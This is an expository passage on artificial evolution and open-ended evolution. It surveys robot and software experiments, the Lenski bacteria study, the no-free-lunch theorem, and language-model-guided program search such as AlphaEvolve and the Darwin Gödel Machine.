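Robots can evolve surprising adaptations. Winfield describes experiments by Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller in which teams of ten robots collected tokens. A robot could gain by pushing a small token alone, but large tokens required several robots, and helping with them could reduce a robot's own success. Teams of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while teams of related robots evolved to help one another with the large ones.

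The biologist William Hamilton had predicted that altruism would spread if the relatedness of two individuals, multiplied by the benefit to the recipient, exceeded the cost to the helper. With a relatedness of one half, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The robots matched this rule quantitatively. Altruism evolved in them from random variation when the beneficiaries shared the altruists' genes, although Hendrycks thinks selfish members will usually exploit a population of altruists.

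In a second example, run only in simulation, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks that recognised patterns on the left and right of a simple artificial eye. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks. When the researchers also penalised connections, the networks evolved separate modules for the two sides and adapted faster to new tasks. The researchers did not select for adaptability, so the result supports the view that evolvability can be a by-product of selection for something else.

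Experiments with new physical bodies have been much smaller. John Long's group studied the evolution of backbones with swimming robots whose tails varied in length and stiffness. The group made the tails by hand from gelatine and tested three robots in each of ten generations, or about 30 in total, whereas selection in each successful Avida population acted on millions of programs. A fabricator that took four hours per robot would need more than 5,000 years to build 12 million.

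Simulation saves time, but robots that evolve in a simulation often perform worse in reality, because the simulation leaves out details of friction, contact or fluid flow that their behaviour depends on. Roboticists call this the reality gap. Winfield also notes that people design the first generation by hand, and that the test arena is usually far simpler than a natural habitat. Long's robots could therefore evolve a better backbone, but could not evolve one where none existed. People also set the tests and choose the parents in most experiments, so Winfield calls the process "robot husbandry".

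More recent work has begun to reduce the dependence on outside equipment. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University reported robots made of magnetic bars that extend and contract. The bars can join into larger robots and add more bars from their surroundings. One four-sided robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. These robots grow and repair themselves with spare parts, but they have no inherited description that could mutate. Each bar also comes with its motors, battery and electronics, the parts that would be hardest for a robot to make.

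## Whether artificial evolution keeps producing new things

Tierra produced parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites, but it did not keep producing new kinds of program indefinitely. According to *More Recent Developments*, artificial evolution tends, like Tierra, to begin with a burst of innovation and then reach a more or less stable state. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new forms for billions of years, which researchers call open-ended evolution.

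If random variation did turn machines into rivals, the danger would depend partly on whether they kept evolving new traits. A population that had stopped could still do harm, but people could study it and build lasting defences, whereas an open-ended population would keep evolving ways past them.

### Activity statistics and the fossil record

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They reasoned that a useful innovation persists, so they gave each genotype (each distinct description) a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the genotype exists. From the counters they calculated three statistics:

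- Diversity is the number of genotypes present.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity. If three factory designs have existed for 10, 50 and 300 years, mean activity is 120.
- New activity measures how many genotypes have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. Bedau and his colleagues controlled for this in Echo, John Holland's artificial world of agents that fight, trade and mate. They paired each run with a "neutral shadow", a parallel simulation with the same mutation rate and with births and deaths at the same times, but in which the choice of which agents reproduced and died was random. They counted activity as evidence of adaptation only if it exceeded the shadow's activity.

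For the natural world they used two catalogues of fossils from the past 540 million years or so. One lists 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They found three classes of evolution:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo with almost no mutation or almost constant mutation |
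| 2. Bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never reached the third class, but its comparison with the fossil record is uneven. Each run of Echo had a single site with a fixed supply of resources, which probably limited the number of genotypes, whereas the fossils come from a whole planet. The fossils also have no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assume that any family that left fossils was well adapted. They acknowledge that recent rocks contain more fossils than old ones, which can exaggerate the growth in diversity.

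Their definition of "unbounded" is also demanding. A quantity counts as unbounded only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least roughly in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would never stop growing.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, report that Geb, Alastair Channon's artificial world of agents with neural networks, has since passed the test and qualified as unbounded. They add that no scientist has claimed that any artificial system matches the creativity of nature, so the test probably detects only part of what people mean by open-endedness.

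Another difficulty is that researchers must decide what to count before they start. Genotype statistics do not directly detect a new kind of thing, such as a group of programs that reproduces as a unit. But Bedau and colleagues expect major innovations to leave traces at lower levels, just as the origin of animals would have shown up in a count of cell types. *TerraLingua* (2026) finds the same difficulty in most definitions of open-endedness, because an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate.

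### Kinds of novelty

Participants in a workshop at York concluded that no single test of open-ended evolution would be enough. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) summarises their 2016 report, which distinguishes continuing novelty from continuing growth in complexity. Novelty includes new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions and improvements in evolvability. Complexity can grow in the entities themselves or in their interactions.

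These categories overlap, since a new kind of entity may exist because of a new adaptation. Packard and his co-authors therefore proposed a simpler list that includes "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions. They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but a model by Arend Hintze shows why they need a criterion like it. The model produces new entities forever, but they are all statistically much the same.

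*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) classifies novelties by how much an observer must change the description of the system to include them.

- A creature with a longer body is an exploratory novelty, because the observer only has to change a number.
- A creature that walks is an expansive novelty. The observer needs a new model, but can build it from the existing concept of moving along the ground.
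- A creature that flies is a transformational novelty, because the observer needs a new concept.

Exploratory novelty can continue for a very long time. A protein of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 types, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than evolution could ever try. A population might therefore keep adapting without ever acquiring a new kind of ability.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

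Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by its effect on an observer. The observer watches a series of outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

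- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later output T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With a fixed amount of experience, the observer always has something harder to predict ahead.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. More experience always makes a given output easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and after that nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could not learn from them, or for an alien who already knew everything in them.

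An open-ended system can also stop producing new things. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. After about a month, it began to gain new abilities more slowly, which they attribute to the limits of the tasks and of the agent's neural network.

Under this definition, the observer chooses what to predict instead of judging what is "interesting". But the definition does not require reproduction or selection, and Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, although it improved by playing against itself. The definition also fits the question of rivalry imperfectly, because a virus that kept changing its coat in familiar ways might escape one vaccine after another without surprising a virologist.

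*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says the literature still has no rigorous definition of open-ended learning. It proposes asking whether a learner must keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero in order to keep improving.

### Why artificial evolution stalls

Taylor starts with a population whose members do not affect one another and whose environment never changes. Selection brings them to a local optimum, a design that no available mutation improves, and they stay there. More flexible mutation might let them reach better designs, but they would still stop at the best one. To keep evolving, they need an environment that keeps changing, and organisms can create these changes for one another. Prey that run faster create a new problem for predators, and the predators' response creates another for the prey.

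A second obstacle is the size of the world. In Geb, the complexity of the most complex individual grows only with the logarithm of the world's length or of the maximum number of neurons, whichever is more limiting. If doubling both limits adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units requires making both about a thousand times as large.

Small populations can also converge too soon. According to the textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, most evolutionary computing uses small populations and strong selection, whereas populations in nature are large and selection is often weak. In a large population under weak selection, variants that are useless at first can survive long enough to become useful.

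Evolution may also stall because every niche is full. Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen tested this in a grid of 401 by 401 cells, each representing a niche. Each individual's offspring had a heritable probability of moving to a different cell. The experimenters occasionally killed all but five individuals, chosen at random. Lineages that moved more often refilled the grid faster, so they were more likely to have members among the next five survivors. In a typical result, the survivors' offspring were about 50% more likely to move than individuals in a population without extinctions. Simulated walking robots also ended up filling more niches when extinctions occurred. These experiments show that emptying niches can favour evolvability, but they do not show how evolution creates new niches, because the grid had the same cells throughout.

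The remaining explanation is that the machines' descriptions, or the world they live in, allow only a few kinds of part. Taylor points out that a physical part has many properties at once. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that when they tried to evolve an oscillating electronic circuit, one circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on its circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had included radio in the evolutionary program. A simulated wire usually has only the properties a programmer gave it, so it could not have become an aerial by accident.

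New abilities can also come from combining parts. Connecting simple instructions in different ways can produce different programs, whereas connecting batteries end to end only raises the voltage. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry takes advantage of the many possible combinations by assigning fitness to groups of particles as well as to single ones. With ten types of particle, there are 2,002 possible groups of five. However, a fixed mathematical function assigns the fitness values, so a fitter group does not necessarily do anything new.

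Taylor's diagnosis is persuasive, but it rests on comparisons with chemistry and a few remarkable circuits rather than on controlled experiments. If he is right, the stagnation of programs is weaker evidence about physical machines than about software. A population of asteroid factories would operate among real metals, radiation and magnetic fields, which have many properties that the factories' designers would not have thought about.

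### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley tried to identify what open-ended evolution requires by removing one ingredient at a time. They proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of passing it. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
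4. Nothing in their descriptions may limit how large or complex they can become.

They then built a world called Chromaria that meets all four. Its creatures are coloured shapes with neural networks. Each starts in the centre and has one chance to plant itself in a place whose colours roughly match its own. If it succeeds, its body stays there. At first only the world's coloured borders are suitable, but each planted body provides colours that later creatures may match. Every creature that plants itself eventually gets a turn to reproduce, so creatures never compete directly.

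To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley prevented the creatures from sensing one another, so that planted bodies created no new opportunities. In each of two worlds, they did five runs with this change and five without it, and stopped each run after 50,000 reproductions. The creatures spread to new places and colours in every normal run and in none of the altered runs. In one world, the average variance in the creatures' positions was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered runs; in the other, it was 1,579 and 625.

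The creatures in the altered runs mutated too, so mutation was not enough to keep Chromaria developing. But the variance only measures how widely the creatures travelled, so it can't show whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end. Normal runs also offered more places to plant, which alone would spread the creatures out. Soros and Stanley did not test the other three conditions in this experiment, and they leave open whether all four together would be enough.

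### POET

In 2019 Stanley, with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, introduced POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an algorithm that evolves problems together with their solvers. Each solver is a simulated two-legged walker, and each problem is an obstacle course. POET starts with nearly flat ground and makes random changes that add gaps, stumps, steps or rough terrain. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.

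Each walker practises on its own course, but POET regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there. These transfers can produce improvements that practice on one course does not. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on one knee. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where the copy had to learn to stand up. The upright walker then outperformed the shuffler when POET moved it back to flat ground. POET also solved difficult courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not master.

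In 2020 the team counted how many new courses the original version of POET created and then solved. The count began to level off after about 20,000 rounds, apparently because the courses could contain only a few kinds of obstacle. An improved version, which could describe a much wider range of landscapes, was still adding solved courses when the experiment ended after 60,000 rounds, though its walkers still did nothing but walk. The continued growth in solved courses supports the view that limited descriptions cause stagnation, but the team had made other improvements too.

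### The field in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat stagnation as the normal result. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity, citing a 2019 article by Stanley. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) also describes a burst followed by stagnation, and proposes a food chain of learning programs that would keep changing one another's environment. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" but finds no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution.

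Much of the experimental work uses Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which smooth, lifelike patterns move across a grid. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) compares patterns on several measures instead of a single score. This produced a diverse population, but the paper claims only that the method "may enable" sustained innovation. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) introduces a measure for steering evolution and tests it in a version of Lenia and two other artificial worlds. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues Sayama's approach with minimal models of how complexity grows. Other researchers use language models to supply the variation.

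None of these papers claims to have reproduced the open-endedness of life. But they also repeat the general judgement that most systems stagnate without measuring it anew, and that judgement is based largely on short runs of small worlds.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running laboratory experiment on evolution shows how much researchers can miss in a short run. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study of EQU, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day the experimenters move 1% of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. Every 500 generations the experimenters freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete with its descendants. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so new mutations have supplied virtually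 all the variation. The populations have passed 75,000 generations.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed. The gains had slowed but not stopped, and a curve with no upper limit fitted them better than one that levelled off. Even so, the curve with no upper limit predicts that the bacteria would grow only about 4.7 times as fast as their ancestor after 2.5 billion generations.

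These results are evidence against the idea that evolution soon stops in a constant environment. The experimenters use the same broth every day, although the bacteria also change conditions for one another. In several flasks, distinct lineages have coexisted for thousands of generations. Most of the improvement is probably exploratory in Taylor's sense, since the bacteria have mainly become better at growing on glucose.

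The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so and grew several times larger. A gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell had been duplicated, and the copy had landed beside a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. The other eleven populations have not evolved this ability.

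Zachary Blount and Lenski's team revived frozen ancestors of the successful population to see whether they would evolve the ability to use citrate again. Later ancestors did so more often than earlier ones, which suggests that previous mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve, much as simpler functions did for EQU. But in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained bacteria that could use citrate within about 100 generations by selecting for them directly. The long wait in Lenski's experiment was therefore partly due to the conditions in the flasks.

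The citrate had been there from the first day, like the radio signals around Bird and Layzell's circuit. A population can take a very long time to make use of what its physical surroundings offer. The bacteria took about 13 years to start using the citrate, but factories that took a year to copy themselves would need 31,500 years to go through the same number of generations.

### How much depends on mutation

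There is strong evidence that mutation is not sufficient for open-ended evolution, because a single population that mutates and still stagnates is enough to show it. Chromaria's altered runs are an example. Echo also showed no adaptation when the mutation rate was close to one, far above Eigen's error threshold. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that even variation, heredity and selection together are sufficient only for a limited kind of evolution. It adds fission, fusion and cooperation as conditions for open-ended evolution, but tests this proposal against the history of life and culture rather than in an experiment.

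The evidence that mutation is necessary is narrower. With almost no mutation, Echo usually contained only one genotype at a time, like the identical asteroid factories, and Lenski's bacteria would also have stayed almost uniform. But mutation was essentially the only source of new variation in these populations. In other systems, self-copying programs emerged without background mutation when random programs could rewrite one another, and AlphaGo improved through learning. Few experiments have removed random mutation from an evolving population but kept another source of new variants.

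Where random changes do help, they seem to work best in moderation. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a computer model of technology and culture in which growth was most likely to continue when random factors were prominent but generally weaker than deterministic ones, and when there were enough resources to discover and adopt improvements. Growth counted as open-ended if it lasted 10,000 generations or reached a fixed ceiling of complexity, so the results cannot establish that it would never stop.

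Engineers who allowed copying errors in the asteroid factories' plans should therefore expect some adaptation if the factories could survive the errors, but not necessarily an endless series of new abilities. Software experiments suggest that the factories would stagnate, while results from the bacteria suggest that a physical population can keep improving for much longer than most software experiments last. Nobody has yet built a physical self-replicating machine that could evolve long enough to settle the question.

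## Whether informed variation searches better than random variation

Random errors supplied the variation in most of the experiments described so far. Engineers who want a faster asteroid factory usually make changes to the plan that they expect to help, rather than changing its symbols at random. This is better if their expectations are reliable. Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about where such expectations come from, and how much they help with new problems, long before any machine could write its own variants.

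### Campbell and his critics

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued for blind variation in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He claimed that every real gain in knowledge depends on a process that produces variants, consistently selects among them, and preserves the ones that succeed. He called variation "blind" when being correct does not make a variant more likely to occur, as with random mutation.

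Campbell knew that people often reach an answer with little trial and error. He thought the shortcuts they use had been discovered earlier through blind trials, and that each shortcut also contained blind trials of its own. A ship's radar, for example, sweeps its beam in every direction, including the many where there is nothing to find, so the ship does not have to explore those directions itself.

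The immune system supports the view that blind trials can produce knowledge. Erden and Faltings describe how immune cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply and mutate, and the descendants that recognise it better multiply further. The body can therefore learn to fight a germ that none of its ancestors encountered.

Critics such as the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Robert Sternberg replied that people's guesses are not blind, because their knowledge and aims make those guesses more likely to succeed. Three factory designs by an experienced engineer are more likely to include one that works than three random designs. Dean Simonton, a psychologist who had long defended Campbell, came to treat blindness as a matter of degree, depending on how much the thinker already knows about whether an idea will work.

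Designers usually do better than blind variation. Campbell could accept this and answer that their knowledge came from earlier blind trials. He may be right about the origin of the knowledge, but that doesn't make the present guess blind. Experience makes a correct guess more likely when a new problem resembles old ones, as it did for the plants in the valley with the alternating climate, even if nobody has tried that solution before.

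### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about how much any search method can achieve without knowledge of the problem. Let f be a table that gives a score to every possible design. A search method, a, tests m different designs and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next one. It ends with a list of m scores, d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂:

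Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every possible table f, so if all tables are equally likely, every method has the same chance of producing any given list of scores, including a list of excellent ones.

Suppose there are three factory plans, A, B and C, and each either works or fails. There are eight possible combinations, and each plan works in four of them. If A fails, four combinations remain, and B and C each work in two of them. The result for A therefore gives no information about the others, and no order of testing is better than any other.

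Knowledge helps by making some combinations more likely than others. Suppose plan C works with probability 0.9 and the other two plans each work with probability 0.5. Engineers who know this will test C first and succeed at the first attempt 90% of the time. Someone who picks a plan at random succeeds 63% of the time. Engineers who wrongly believe that A is the best plan succeed only 50% of the time, so they would do better to choose at random.

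The theorem is consistent with one search method being better than another in practice, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible tables. In most of those tables, similar designs have unrelated scores. The scores of real designs usually follow some pattern. Evolution by mutation and selection relies on that pattern too, since it works only if the offspring of a good parent are more likely than a random design to be good. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer random mutation to design.

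It also counts only the number of tests, not the effort of choosing what to test. If an informed change takes a thousand times as much effort to produce as a random one, and tests take none, it must be over a thousand times as likely to succeed to be worthwhile. When each test means building a factory on an asteroid, the effort of choosing the change hardly matters.

A designer can know how to improve individuals without knowing how to keep their population large, as an early artificial-life experiment described in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) illustrates. David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved creatures in a simulated world, and Ackley noticed that even the most successful ones were ignoring some resources. He edited their genes so that they would use these resources. The edited creatures scored higher as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller,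 and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations.

Ackley and Littman tested whether it helps to pass on improvements acquired during life. They gave each of about a million programs a "gene" and a working copy of it, the "body", which changed as the program tried to solve a problem. When successful programs passed on the improved body, they found solutions almost twice as good as in a run where they passed on the original gene. The changes to the body were still random, so the advantage came from keeping successful changes rather than from generating better ones.

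### A language model in place of mutation

A language model can make better guesses about programs because it has been trained on many examples of what programmers write. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used such a model to generate mutations. Its training data included changes programmers had made to code on GitHub, each with a short note about its purpose. Given a program and a note, the model writes a change to match the note.

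The experimenters first compared the model with random mutation on a repair task. The program was supposed to add four bits and report whether the sum was odd. The experimenters introduced up to five bugs: four wrong variable names and one wrong number. Each attempt had to fix every bug with a single edit. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 random edits fixed all five, though the model could. Extra wrong names made little difference to the model's success rate, which fell only when the experimenters added the wrong number, a different kind of mistake.

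The exponential fall reflects the difficulty Drexler described, in which one improvement requires several matching changes. If a random edit corrects a particular bug once in 50 attempts, it corrects five at once about once in 300 million. But the task particularly favoured the model, because programmers often correct wrong names and its training therefore fitted the problem well. Random mutation also could not fix one bug at a time and keep each success, as the programs in Avida could when simpler functions earned them processor time.

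In the main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used the model in a domain it had not encountered in training. Each program was a set of instructions for building a simulated robot from weights and springs, and its score was how far the robot travelled. The search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts designs into niches and keeps only the best design in each. The robot's height, width and mass defined 1,728 niches. The algorithm repeatedly picked an occupied niche at random, and the model edited the program in it. The algorithm kept the result if its niche was empty or if it scored higher than the design already there. From a single crude starting program, most runs filled nearly all the niches in about a million trials.

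The model's knowledge still had to fit the problem. Its edits were more useful when the experimenters rewrote the robot-building commands to look more like ordinary Python code. It also performed much better after further training on edits that earlier searches had accepted. Campbell might have called this a shortcut built from earlier trials, although those trials were already partly informed.

### AlphaEvolve

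AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
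2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and instructions for improving the parent.
3. A language model proposes an edit, and the system applies it to the parent.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so that poor programs don't take up time on the hard ones.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", groups of programs that evolve largely on their own. This lets it keep several different approaches instead of only the current best.

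In AlphaEvolve, the model directs the variation and people direct the selection, so it belongs to the breeder scenario. Directing the selection can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes 49 when applied repeatedly. The program that found the new method was the product of 15 mutations. According to *AlphaEvolve*, an account by the software company Composio, DeepMind tested which parts of the system mattered, using matrix multiplication and the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The full system did better than versions that kept editing the starting program instead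 of building on earlier successes, left the context out of the prompts, allowed changes to only part of the program or used only a small model.

The version that always returned to the starting program could still select the best single edit, but it couldn't accumulate improvements. Even a well-informed designer therefore gains from selection over many generations. The experiment does not measure how much better the model's edits are than random ones.

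Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, gives some indirect evidence on whether informed variation searches better. FunSearch used smaller models and needed millions of model-written programs, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better guesses probably account for part of the difference, but AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more information about earlier attempts. Reducing the number of trials matters because a single AlphaEvolve test can take about 100 hours of computing.

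### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve's main loop, the program being improved does not help propose the improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of each change.

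Their machine evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. The model never changes, but the agent can edit the program around it. The process begins with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
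2. The parent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying model may have seen some of these tasks in training, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing agents that use the same model. The improvements also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19% and the best agent 59.5%.

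Zhang and colleagues then tested two versions of the system, each with one part removed, and the full system did better than both. In one version, the first agent wrote every edit, so improvements in the agents never produced a better editor. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a single bad edit made every later improvement harder.

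The archive helped for much the same reason that unfit programs helped in Avida. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents, in rounds 4 and 56, performed worse than their parents before performance rose to a new high. Even designers who make informed changes can misjudge which versions will lead to later improvements.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving agents, because both involve editing code. The loss of progress when the first agent made all the edits supports this assumption, but an agent could still get better at one skill without getting better at the other. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how all its descendants perform. This is a similar idea to Harris's lineage exponent.

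People also set the rules by which the Darwin Gödel Machine chose parents and kept its archive, and the system could not change them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure that produces their own modifications. That procedure is then subject to trial as well, and a change to it can make later modifications better or worse.

### Programs that fight one another

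The tests for AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine stay the same throughout a run, whereas in nature competitors also change. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this difference in Core War, the game to which Rasmussen had added random mutation. The goal of each program, or "warrior", is to crash its opponents and be the last one running. A language model wrote and edited the warriors.

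The experimenters began with fixed opponents. On average, a warrior that the model wrote without feedback beat 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. When the model wrote eight such warriors, 22.1% of the human ones lost to at least one of them. The experimenters then evolved a separate warrior against each human opponent, for 1,000 steps each, and the resulting collection beat 89.1% of the human warriors. Selection can therefore take a model far beyond its first guesses. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from building on earlier successes, because evolution also had far more than eight attempts.

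Most evolved warriors were specialists. On average, each defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human-designed warriors. The next experiment therefore ran the search in rounds, and each new warrior fought the winners of previous rounds. Later warriors did better against human-designed opponents they had never faced. Fighting a series of different opponents apparently favoured methods that work against many kinds of warrior.

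Kumar and colleagues also tested a version of MAP-Elites with only one niche, so the best warrior displaced all others. This version produced worse results, especially in later rounds. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an informed source of variation worked better when the search kept a variety of ancestors.

One paper on Core War argues that random mutation would be much slower than using a language model, because most random changes leave a warrior (a competing program) that doesn't work. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not measure the difference. Preliminary tests also found no significant benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve's developers did find a benefit. Perhaps training data contains so little of Core War's language that a larger model gains little relevant knowledge.

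### When the variants resemble one another

Random mutation is biased toward certain designs only by the way it makes changes. A language model tends to write code similar to its training data, which is useful when that kind of code works but can limit the search to a small range of designs.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this tendency without selection. They gave a language model a short program for moving around a grid and asked for a mutated version, then a mutation of that, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid result. They counted the different programs and the different structures, treating two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as "left" or "right".

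In 150 of the model's chains, which used 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain produced about 10 structures. Random mutation, which replaced part of the program with a random piece, produced about 143. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that a search never tests the same design twice, so a search that keeps returning to old designs can do worse than the theorem suggests.

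The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table gives the average results of 30 chains for each of four prompts, with random mutation for comparison.

| Source of changes | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
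| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The last three prompts ask for modest changes, whereas random mutation could replace a large part of a program at once. This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't easily explain all of it, because 300 small changes could also have led far from the starting point. Gurkan and colleagues found that prompts with similar meanings could give very different results, so it is hard to predict which prompts will preserve variety.

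Variety also depended on the model. One chain written by Claude Sonnet 4 contained only six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when it reasoned before answering, produced as many as 225 structures, more than random mutation did. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more variety when they reasoned. These comparisons used only one chain per model and prompt, so they are less reliable than the comparison of prompts.

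These results concern one small artificial language, and Gurkan and colleagues did not measure how well any of the programs worked. Most of the 143 structures that random mutation produced may have been useless, and programs with the same structure can behave differently. The experiment therefore shows that a model can explore fewer structures than random mutation does, but not that it finds fewer good designs.

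The loss of variety was different in *Digital Red Queen*, where warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike over the rounds while their code stayed as varied as before. Selection probably caused this, because different code can carry out the same successful strategy, much as eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals. The convergence in behavior was weak, and the experimenters could detect it only by combining many runs.

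Searches can recover some variety without giving up informed changes. Niches and islands keep unusual designs from disappearing as soon as a better one arrives. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) found that showing a model two or three parent programs instead of one generally helped it evolve the simulated robots that Lehman's team studied. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when only one measure mattered. They suggest that this gives the model more varied examples, because programs that excel on different measures have different structures.

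### The role left for chance

All of these systems use chance, though none relies on copying errors. A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text and the software samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different edits. Lehman's team also randomly picked one of three instructions for each edit, and AlphaEvolve can randomly vary the wording of its prompts. This randomness spreads the attempts over more of the edits that seem promising, but the variation is still directed, because useful edits are more likely than under blind mutation.

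Choosing parents at random also guards against discarding a design whose descendants would have been the best. Nobody can reliably tell which of today's designs those are, so it is sensible to let several of them reproduce. Campbell's argument is strongest here, because when nobody knows enough to predict which option is best, trying several is the only way to find out.

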